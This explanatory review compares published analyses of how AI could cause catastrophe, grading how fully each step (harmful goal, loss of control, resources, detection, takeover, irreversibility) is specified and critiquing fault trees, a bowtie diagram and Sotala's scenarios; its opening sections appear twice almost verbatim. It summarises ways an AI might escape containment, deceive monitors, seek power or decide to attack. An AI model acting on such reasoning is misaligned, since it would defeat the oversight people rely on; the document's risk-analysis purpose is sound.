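# Which steps published analyses of AI catastrophe leave abstract, and why

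## What a pathway analysis is and when a step counts as specified

A pathway analysis is a published account of the sequence of events by which artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe. Philosophers, computer scientists and risk analysts write them under various names. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "threat model" for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms that might end in catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling", partly because "threat" suggests a hostile actor and some AI risks have none. Chin defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is one in which humanity loses its long-term potential, most obviously by dying out.

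The idea of analysing a disaster event by event comes from engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke reactor accidents into smaller events, estimated a probability for each and combined the results. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count that study among the precursors of AI risk modelling. They explain that its method transfers badly because reactor engineers can specify most failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

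Regulators now want such analyses anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those methods are. Chin complains of a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present capabilities to a catastrophe. Testing that complaint requires examining each step in the existing accounts.

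### Goals, forecasts and stories

Much of the best-known writing on AI danger concerns the goals an AI system might have. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two theses that this writing often relies on, both associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goal are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The two theses are combined in the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence built to make paperclips, which kills humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

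If both theses are true, a capable system could have a motive for doing enormous harm, but we still don't know how it would get control of the factories. In a 2002 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Bostrom warns of a badly designed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". A pathway analysis has to explain how that advantage would give it the power. The Problem of Power-Seeking, one of two arguments that Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review in *Artificial Intelligence*, leaves a similar gap. It concludes that advanced systems would, under certain assumptions, probably engage in dangerous power-seeking, but it doesn't establish whether they would succeed.

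A pathway analysis describes a mechanism by which a catastrophe could happen, and it need not say how probable the catastrophe is. This differs from forecasting, where someone can estimate a probability without any mechanism in mind, for instance by averaging the opinions of experts. Bales compares pathway analysis with risk modelling at NASA, where engineers study mission failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe*, set out the conditions for a catastrophe in a tree diagram but put no numbers on them, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain. Some authors do attach numbers, but the two tasks are separable, and Jackson and colleagues report that work on catastrophic AI risk has advanced much further in building scenarios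 than in estimating their likelihood.

Stories raise a different difficulty, because each added event that might not happen makes the whole story less likely. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, wanted to get away from the single familiar plot in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, Sotala concedes that critics are right to object to the "burdensome details" of such a plot. If a story has five turns, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 33 per cent. Readers nevertheless tend to find more detailed stories more convincing.

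An author might give this objection as a reason for leaving a step blank. I do not find this reason persuasive, because an author can say what a step involves without narrating how it would unfold.

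## What a pathway analysis is and when a step counts as specified

A pathway analysis is a published account of the sequence of events by which artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe. Philosophers, computer scientists and risk analysts write them under various names. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms that might end in catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling", partly because "threat" suggests a hostile actor and some AI risks have none. Chin defines catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is a narrower and worse case, in which humanity loses its long-term potential, most obviously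 by dying out.

The idea of analysing a disaster event by event comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts broke reactor accidents into smaller events, estimated a probability for each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts that study among the precursors of AI risk modelling, but explains that its method transfers badly because engineers can specify most reactor failures in advance, while nobody can do that for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings.

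Regulators now want such analyses. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those methods are. Chin complains of a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present capabilities to a catastrophe. Testing that complaint requires examining each step in the existing accounts.

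### Goals, forecasts and stories

Much of the best-known writing on AI danger concerns the goals an AI system might have. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two theses on which this writing often rests, both associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goal are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Together they yield the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence told to make paperclips, which kills humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

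If both theses are true, a capable system could have a motive for doing enormous harm, but we still know nothing about how it would gain control of the factories. In a 2002 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Bostrom warns of a badly designed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". A pathway analysis needs to explain how that advantage would give it that power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two arguments, including the Problem of Power-Seeking. Its conclusion is that advanced systems would, under certain assumptions, probably engage in dangerous power-seeking, but it also leaves open whether they would succeed.

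A pathway analysis describes a mechanism by which a catastrophe could happen, and it can do this without giving a probability. A forecaster estimates a probability, and can do so without considering any mechanism, for instance by averaging expert opinions. Bales compares pathway analysis with risk modelling at NASA, where engineers study mission failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. In *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) set out the conditions for a catastrophe in a tree diagram but put no numbers on them, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain. Some authors do add numbers, but describing a pathway and estimating its probability are separable tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that writers on catastrophic AI risk have become better at building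 scenarios but still have few methods for estimating how likely they are.

Stories raise a different difficulty. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, wanted to get away from the single familiar plot in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, Sotala concedes that critics are right to object to the "burdensome details" of such a plot. Each added turn that might not happen makes the whole story less likely. If a story has five turns, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 33 per cent.

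This objection is a weak reason for leaving a step blank, because an author can specify a step without committing to one scenario. Sotala, for example, lists both ways an AI might escape its developers and reasons its owners might release it on purpose, such as competitive pressure, so readers can examine each route.

### The seven steps

Authors divide their pathways differently. Barrett and Baum use five stages, from the construction of a self-improving AI to the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one chain that runs through a disaster and another that need not include a sudden disaster. To compare these accounts, this report uses a common list of seven steps.

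1. Harmful goal: an AI system, or a person directing one, pursues an aim that would do great damage.
2. Loss of developer control: the people who built the system can no longer correct it, restrict it or switch it off.
3. Physical resources: the system obtains the money, equipment and labour that its later actions require.
4. Detection and response: the institutions that could stop the process fail to notice it, or notice and fail to stop it.
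5. Coordination between AI systems: several systems, or several copies of one, act together.
6. The catastrophic act or seizure of power: the mass harm takes place, or control over society passes out of human hands.
7. Irreversibility: the survivors, if there are any, cannot restore what humanity has lost.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The first step is usually misalignment, but a terrorist using an obedient system would also satisfy it. Many authors describe the sixth step with Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future.

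The last two terms sound similar, and authors disagree about what remains to be explained once either applies. Barrett and Baum assume for their model, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage is not yet a catastrophe. On that assumption, an author still has to explain why the system would go on to do something terrible. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome in itself, even if people live in material comfort. An author who agrees with them doesn't have to explain a terrible act, but does have to show that the disempowerment is permanent.

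Few pathways need all seven steps. A pathway with only one AI system doesn't need a coordination step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a gradual process in which small improvements in AI weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any system having to escape. When a pathway does need a step, support for an adjacent step is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki state as a rule that each arrow in the diagram requires its own argument.

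### Four grades of specification

An imaginary bank can illustrate how much an author has to write before a step counts as specified. The bank loses money on its bonds in March and closes in June. A bank can sometimes carry paper losses for years, so something else has to happen between the loss and the closure, and in this case the bank runs out of cash.

If the writer goes straight from the bond losses to the closure, the step is absent. If the writer adds only that "the bank then ran out of cash", the step is named, but readers don't learn how it happened. The step is explained if the writer says that large depositors read the accounts and moved their money elsewhere, other depositors followed, and the bank could not sell its bonds fast enough to pay them all.

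For the step to be supported, the writer must also give conditions, evidence and possible obstacles. In the bank run example, the bank held £1 billion in cash and could raise another £1.5 billion within two days. Ten depositors held £3 billion there in total, nearly all of it above the insured limit, and depositors at other banks had moved just as quickly in earlier runs. The central bank could have lent against the bonds, but it needed three days to value them. A sceptical reader can check these claims and might find, for example, that the central bank usually needs only one day to value such bonds.

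A step is abstract if the analysis needs it but the author omits it or only names it. The grades measure how much an author has given readers to assess, so an abstract step can still be true, as "The bank then ran out of cash" was. A supported step can also be improbable, since an author can be candid about conditions that will seldom hold.

A step can earn the highest grade without giving instructions. The fourth version of the bank's failure is more about why the safeguards were too slow than about how someone could bring down a bank. Sienicki and Sienicki try to do something similar for AI by examining how barriers could fail while declining to develop methods of causing damage.

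The grades are this reference's own reading of the texts. None of the authors sorted their steps this way, and other readers may place some of them differently. Most of the hard cases will fall between named and explained. For example, "by social manipulation" is more informative than a bare outcome but much less informative than the account of the depositors.

### The analyses compared

The comparison also includes three arguments by philosophers. Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, published in the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), condenses a long report he released in April 2021. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2025) and Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* address closely related questions.

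The comparison also includes a 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. A RAND scientist discussed the same question for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. RAND states that all its research reports go through peer review. This notice is attached to *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), among others.

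| Analysis | Year | Venue | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | 2017 | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Journal article |
| Sotala | 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, edited by Roman Yampolskiy | Chapter in an edited book |
| Carlsmith | 2021, shorter version 2025 | Report, then *Essays on Longtermism* | Report, then chapter in an edited book |
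| Bales, on AI takeover | 2024 | *The Philosophical Quarterly* | Journal article |
| Dung | 2025 | *AI & Society* | Journal article |
| Bales, on polycrisis | 2025 | *AI & Society*, Open Forum section | Journal article |
| Kasirzadeh | 2025, first version 2024 | *Philosophical Studies* | Journal article |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 2025 | International Conference on Machine Learning | Conference paper |
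| RAND's extinction report | 2025 | RAND Corporation | Institutional report, with RAND's own peer review |
| Chin | 2025 | Posted online | Preprint |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | 2026 | Posted online | Preprint |

The last two are preprints, which were posted without first going through journal or conference review. One can reasonably argue for excluding such work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) limited their review of 81 papers on the subject to peer-reviewed publications because they expected those to have faced closer scrutiny. They also repeat an older observation that blogs, books and commentaries outside peer review dominate the debate.

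The preprints by Chin and by Sienicki and Sienicki are worth including because they set out to trace connections that they think other accounts pass over too quickly. Leaving them out could make the gaps in the literature look larger than they are. Peer review also doesn't guarantee that a paper explains how a step would happen. If an argument starts from the premise that an AI acquires vast resources, a referee can approve it as valid without asking how the AI would acquire them.

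The table is a selection. *Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing systematic review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, reports that the field has no consolidated overview of its threat models.

### Steps left out on purpose

Some missing steps are not faults. In the paper on AI takeover, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. The paper does not need to fully explain how the systems would gain that power, and does not do so, because its conclusion is conditional on their having it.

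Bales takes a similar approach to polycrisis, a set of AI-related harms that make one another worse. The argument starts from a future in which no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has insatiable aims. The paper is meant to make it plausible that these harms could grow into an existential catastrophe, so it is fair to ask how they would. It doesn't need to explain how an insatiable agent seizes power, because it assumes there isn't one.

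One way to tell the cases apart is to write out the author's conclusion with all its conditions, and then suppose that the missing step never happens. If the conclusion could still be true, the step is outside the analysis's scope; otherwise, the conclusion depends on it. For example, the claim that AI will probably disempower humanity this century would be false if AI systems never obtained the means to do it, so it depends on that step.

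Whether a step counts as specified can change when someone else uses the analysis. Barrett and Baum make the failure of containment a condition of catastrophe, but say in a note that they do not model containment measures taken by the rest of society. That omission is reasonable in a map of pathways without numbers, but they also offer the map as a foundation for calculating risk. Suppose an analyst uses it that way and estimates that the restrictions built into an AI would fail half the time. If society's response would stop half of those failures from becoming failures of containment as a whole, containment would fail 25 per cent of the time, but an analyst who left out that response would estimate 50 per cent.

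## Fault trees and barrier diagrams

Engineers draw a fault tree with the accident at the top, the events that could cause it below, and the causes of those events below them, down to the level where the analyst stops. Gates connect the events. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst has to decide which events to break down further, so drawing an account of AI catastrophe as a fault tree lets a reader see which steps it leaves abstract.

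Barrett and Baum's tree covers catastrophes that follow from self-improvement. In the first of its five stages, people build a "seed AI", a system that can create more intelligent successors. The seed AI does this repeatedly, in a process known as takeoff, until one or more superintelligences exist. In the fourth stage a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and in the fifth it uses this advantage to cause a catastrophe.

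### Fifty boxes

Barrett and Baum's tree has six conditions near the top, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur. Superintelligence through takeoff must be possible, somebody must create a seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting. Barrett and Baum break some of these conditions down further and leave others whole. As their text describes it, the tree has fifty boxes at the bottom.

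| Stage | Bottom boxes | What the boxes distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Building a seed AI | 9 | Kinds of seed AI, including three steps for emulating a human brain in software |
| Takeoff and arrival of superintelligence (two stages that share boxes) | 7 | Whether superintelligence is possible at all; fast or slow takeoff, each through more hardware, faster hardware or better software |
| Gaining decisive strategic advantage | 2 | A superintelligence that nobody tried to contain; one that escapes containment |
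| Using the advantage to cause a catastrophe | 32 | Thirty ways in which human attempts at safe goals could fail; the AI not correcting its own goals; the absence of deterrence |

Thirty of the thirty-two boxes in the last row come from multiplying categories, not from studying thirty separate mechanisms. Barrett and Baum combine three approaches to making goals safe (mathematical proof, training the AI during takeoff, and anything else), five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen. They call this part of the model exploratory and expect to change it. All thirty-two boxes concern what the AI would be trying to do or what might dissuade it, and none covers how it would harm people.

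The tree gives the least detail at its fourth stage. For the escape box, Barrett and Baum repeat some suggestions from Bostrom: a superintelligence might trick the people guarding it, use a channel its designers had not foreseen, or pretend to malfunction. These are ways to get out of a laboratory, but world domination would take much more, since governments, companies and armies would presumably resist. The model omits society's defences and uses one box to cover the whole struggle between failed containment and decisive strategic advantage.

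Barrett and Baum discuss physical resources only in a footnote. They suggest that one might argue that an AI able to reach more computing hardware than its designers intended could probably reach most of the world's hardware at once. They don't explain how, and they don't mention money, factories or workers.

The tree was built from published literature, which covered goals much more fully than power struggles. This probably explains its unevenness.

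### How one closed box can decide the answer

Since Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree, it may help to see what would happen if somebody did. When the events under a gate are independent, the formulas are:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the events are not independent, the analyst must use conditional probabilities. Under an AND gate, for instance, the analyst multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given that the first has happened.

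In a small fault tree with invented numbers, a catastrophe requires that somebody builds a dangerous system, that its goals are harmful, and that it prevails over society. Developers could build the system by any of three routes, with probabilities of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The OR formula gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 50 per cent. The goals could go wrong in two ways, with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, which gives 44 per cent. The tree doesn't break down "it prevails over society" any further, and the analyst guesses 30 per cent for it. Multiplying the three results gives a catastrophe probability of about 6.5 per cent.

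Now suppose the analyst knows nothing about the first route, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The final answer then ranges from 3.7 to 13.2 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be wider without the other two routes. The closed box has no alternatives to limit its effect in this way. If reasonable people could put its probability anywhere between 1 and 90 per cent, the final answer ranges from 0.2 to 19.6 per cent, a ninetyfold difference. Further work on the routes or the goals would not narrow that range much.

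Dividing a box in the diagram into smaller steps would replace one unanswerable question with several that people could investigate, such as how quickly banks freeze suspicious accounts, though some uncertainty would remain.

The choice of gates in a fault tree can matter as much as the probabilities. Barrett and Baum label two of their goal safety gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which kind belongs there. One of these gates joins four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI. Suppose each measure has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough to keep the goals safe, all four must fail for safety to fail, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent. If all four are necessary, the chance that safety fails is 76 per cent.

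The paper describes the gate under "containment fails" inconsistently. In one sentence, containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next, the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, the first reading gives a 75 per cent chance of failure and the second gives 25. The second fits the paper's own definition of containment better, since a superintelligence that stays contained has not gained any advantage. Anyone putting numbers in this tree would first need to choose between the two readings.

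### A chain from a work of fiction

Chin uses a simpler method with a wider scope. It identifies a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence for each of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions:

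- intent: whether anybody means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the harm comes from an AI succeeding at something or failing at it
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback loops
- reach: whether the harm spills over onto outsiders
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on one

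The dimensions are meant for matching countermeasures to kinds of risk. Deliberate misuse, for example, calls for checks on customers, while accidents call for better investigation of failures. The dimensions are less useful for explaining how a catastrophe would happen. Chin labels sudden loss of control "internalized", a term for harm that falls mostly on those directly involved, even though the consequence in this case is human extinction.

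The chain for that risk is short. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is that everyone dies. Chin openly takes this chain from a fictitious scenario and concedes that some readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic. The paper complains about missing detail, and its need to rely on fiction here illustrates the problem.

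According to Chin, people who worry about sudden loss of control spend less effort on concrete scenarios because they mostly want to prevent superintelligence or align it with human preferences. Their arguments present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, without describing the physical events in between.

This seems fair as a description of priorities. If nothing could stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed, the details of its victory would make little difference to policy, but whether anything could stop it is disputed. Someone who thinks that a biosurveillance network or a suspicious supplier might foil the plan has good reason to want the details, because they would show which defences to strengthen. Chin puts the countermeasures for this risk mainly upstream, before anyone builds the system, which is the right place for them only if the later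 defences are hopeless.

Chin's real-world comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government and began 17 years of dictatorship. The coup shows that an established government can lose control quickly and that its citizens may not get control back for a long time. It is less helpful for explaining how an AI would get resources, because the Chilean military already had soldiers, weapons and a chain of command, while an AI would have to acquire some equivalent. Chin finds it conceivable that an AI could organise something similar through remote coordination, but does not develop the point.

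The treatment of biological weapons is better grounded. It starts with a malicious person using an AI tool, and Chin cites research on both sides of the dispute over how much language models help such a person. The historical case is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had specialist knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, so a reader can at least ask whether AI would remove the need for either.

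At the other extreme, the entry for the event that triggers a geopolitical catastrophe is "Could be triggered by any event". Chin acknowledges that the hazard and event are hard to identify for that risk, and that each chain shows only one scenario, without probabilities.

### Putting numbers on barriers

A preprint posted in June 2026 focuses on probabilities and presents a bowtie diagram of loss of human control over advanced AI. A bowtie diagram puts the feared event in the middle, threats that could cause it on the left, and its consequences on the right. Each line connecting the event to a threat or consequence passes through one or more barriers. This diagram has six threats, including deceptive AI systems, power-seeking and malicious misuse, and six consequences, ranging from infrastructure collapse to extinction. It has seventeen preventive barriers on the left and thirteen mitigating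 barriers on the right, with each barrier counted once for every line it appears on.

For each threat, the analysts multiply its starting probability by the probability that each barrier fails when needed. Deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it has an opportunity not to, has a starting probability of 20 per cent. Its barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that work for more capable systems, with failure probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 per cent. That gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7 per cent. Adding the results for all six threats, using central values, gives about 12.4 per cent.

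The analysts then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs, drawing every input at random from a range around its central value. The median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the runs fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

That interval is very narrow for a question on which experts disagree so widely. Each run of the simulation draws the inputs independently, so an optimistic value for one barrier tends to cancel a pessimistic value for another. But experts who are too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about the rest. The total would be about 4 per cent if every input were at the bottom of its range and about 30 per cent if every input were at the top. Even in the analysts' own sensitivity test, changing only the starting probabilities of the six threats moves the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, which goes outside the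 interval.

The analysts drew on books, surveys and reports for their inputs, and their appendix has a note for each number. For eleven of the seventeen preventive barriers, they write that they had no direct quotation for the value or range and inferred it.

The analysts put the probability that sandboxing (running an AI in an isolated computing environment) fails at 50 to 70 per cent. They based this largely on a page on the online forum LessWrong about "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another, who plays the guard, into letting it out. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reportedly succeeded on many occasions but not all, and a persuasive AI might do as well. But the experiments test a guard's willpower, and a sandbox can also fail because of a software flaw or because an operator finds the restrictions inconvenient.

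The 45 per cent failure rate for alignment techniques has a different problem. It rests partly on Carlsmith's 40 per cent probability that building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use. Carlsmith was judging how hard a problem will be, which is different from how often a set of techniques will fail.

Engineers can estimate how often a pressure valve fails by testing a large number of valves and counting how many stick. Nobody can yet test the containment of a superintelligence this way, and a failure probability that isn't based on tests leaves the mechanism of failure unspecified. The analysts say that emergency isolation of a runaway AI would fail 65 per cent of the time. It might fail because copies were running elsewhere, because hospitals depended on the system and nobody dared disconnect it,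 or because nobody noticed in time. The 65 per cent figure is equally compatible with all three causes, though each would need a different remedy.

How each barrier fails also determines whether the failure rates can be multiplied, because multiplying them assumes that the barriers fail independently. An AI capable of deceiving its developers might use the same skill to pass its training, fool its monitors and defeat the alignment techniques. If the three barriers against deception failed together as often as their individual rates allow, they would all fail 45 per cent of the time, and the contribution of deceptive alignment would rise from 2.7 to 9 per cent. The analysts list independence among their assumptions and warn that correlated failures could make their estimate too low. To correct it, they would need to explain how each barrier fails.

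The right-hand side of the diagram has worse problems, and its low severity score gives no reason to think that losing control would be mild. The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and take this as a sign that mitigation works in most scenarios. But their formula has already multiplied every consequence by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Without that factor the score is about 14, which exceeds the maximum because the formula adds six consequences together.

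The bowtie still has some use. Its sensitivity test ranks the analysts' assumptions, and in that test stronger alignment techniques lower the risk more than better access controls do. But this ranking also depends on the inputs.

### An argument for every arrow

Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities. Their main chain runs from an AI-related hazard to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery, and an existential outcome. Their rule about arrows guards against treating evidence of serious harm as evidence of extinction. For example, there are documented cases of electricity failures spreading to communications, but these don't show that survivors could never rebuild.

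This concern leads them to an identity that Barrett and Baum's tree, which stops at catastrophe, has no place for:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding every existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. The last term accounts for a gradual loss of human influence without a disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against reading Q, the recovery rate, by itself. Q can fall even as safety improves, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent, with 4 percentage points from a recoverable kind and 1 point from a severe kind that becomes existential half the time. Q is then 90 per cent, and the existential risk from catastrophes is 0.5 per cent. New safeguards then cut the recoverable kind to 1 point and the severe kind to 0.8. The existential risk falls to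 0.4 per cent, but Q also falls, to about 78 per cent, because the safeguards mostly prevented disasters that people would have recovered from anyway.

Sienicki and Sienicki are also wary of multiplying risk factors together. They suggest that an autonomous system's danger depends on its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic skill and misalignment, and on the weakness of the safeguards around it. If an analyst multiplied these, a zero for any of them would reduce the danger to zero, yet a single brief action could do lasting damage without any persistence. They therefore write the relationship as an unspecified function, with no weights or scale. This avoids false precision, but readers can't use the function to calculate the danger.

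The analyses are strongest on harmful goals. Suppose developers score an AI's behaviour with a measure that differs from their true evaluation by at most ε for every available course of action. An AI that maximises the measure can then fall short of the best available result by at most 2ε. A small error is therefore tolerable if it is small for every course of action. The danger is an error that looks small in testing but is large for untested courses of action, which a powerful optimiser may choose. The analyses connect this to published work on badly specified objectives and note what could still prevent harm, such as restricted permissions.

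Fault trees and barrier diagrams also represent intervention well. People must detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act, though automatic limits can sometimes work without anyone detecting or understanding the problem. Any of these steps can fail. Tests may miss behaviour that appears only in use, responsibility may be divided, or an essential service may have no substitute for the system that should be switched off.

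Sienicki and Sienicki's argument about resources is mostly about why an AI would want them. Having more options can never lower the best result a system could achieve, provided that it gives up nothing to get them, but they add that acquiring resources does require giving something up and may provoke a response. They mention that operators might widen a system's access over time, but they don't describe the steps an AI would take to obtain anything.

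The table grades all four analyses. For Chin, the grades apply to the chain for sudden loss of control.

| Step | Barrett and Baum | Chin | June 2026 bowtie | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | Explained | Explained | Named | Supported |
| Loss of developer control | Explained | Named | Named | Explained |
| Physical resources | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Detection and response | Named | Named | Named | Explained |
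| Coordination between AI systems | Named | Not needed | Absent | Named |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Named | Named | Named | Explained |
| Irreversibility | Absent | Named | Named | Named |

Some of these grades are debatable. A generous reader might count the catastrophic act as explained in Chin, who identifies weapons, though killing every human being requires more than possessing them. Sienicki and Sienicki get their grade on the same step for describing how failures spread between electricity, communications and logistics, not for any method of attack, since they declare their analysis non-operational. Barrett and Baum mention coordination in passing, when they refer to a seed AI that might coordinate copies of itself, and Sienicki and Sienicki give it little more than a sentence.

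Sienicki and Sienicki discuss irreversibility at length, but their grade for it in the last column is low. They carefully define three permanent outcomes and point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. The grade is low because they ask for evidence that every realistic route to recovery would stay closed, and they don't claim to have it.

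## Sotala's catalogue of routes to catastrophe

Kaj Sotala's chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" tries to expand the least detailed part of Barrett and Baum's tree, which is how an AI would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The chapter was also published in Polish, as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024). Sotala writes that the usual argument for AI risk claims both that an AI could become capable of serious harm and that it could act on values at odds with humanity's. The chapter covers capability and refers readers to Barrett and Baum for values.

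Sotala divides the familiar takeover story into five elements and lists options for each. The elements are how large the AI's advantage is, when it turns on people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and how many AIs there are. A complete scenario combines one option from each list. The scenarios are "disjunctive" because the options in each list are joined by "or", so blocking one leaves the others open.

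### A lower bar than world domination

Most earlier writers asked how an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala thinks this sets the bar too high, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by destroying most of civilisation and perishing in the process. Sotala therefore asks how an AI could gain at least a major strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophic risk here is one that could seriously damage human welfare worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

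There is a sensible case for keeping world domination as the bar, since defences that could stop an AI capable of it would probably stop a weaker one too. Sotala accepts this, but worries that readers who come to think domination very unlikely will dismiss the whole subject. Some defences might also prevent domination without preventing mass death.

A lower threshold makes part of the explanation easier, because an author no longer has to show how one system overcomes every government and army and then keeps its position. (According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.) The author only has to show that the AI could get past existing defences in some crucial area, and the AI need not be superintelligent. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal needs only ordinary human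 intelligence to start a world war.

The lower bar makes it harder to explain why an AI would attack. An AI that can dominate the world has little to fear from its victims, but one that can only kill ten million people would leave billions of survivors with every reason to destroy it. Sotala acknowledges that the AI's reasons for attacking need more analysis when the bar is lower.

The lower threshold for catastrophe also leaves extinction unexplained. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, which could contribute to an even worse failure in a later AI project. That is a good reason to worry about smaller disasters, but the later failure would need its own explanation.

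### When an AI would turn on people

Sotala borrows a simple model from a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman. A rational AI attacks if:

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

P is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and EU is expected utility, or how good the AI expects an outcome to be by the standard of its own goals. If success is better for the AI than failure, the condition is equivalent to:

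P > [EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)] ÷ [EU(success) − EU(failure)]

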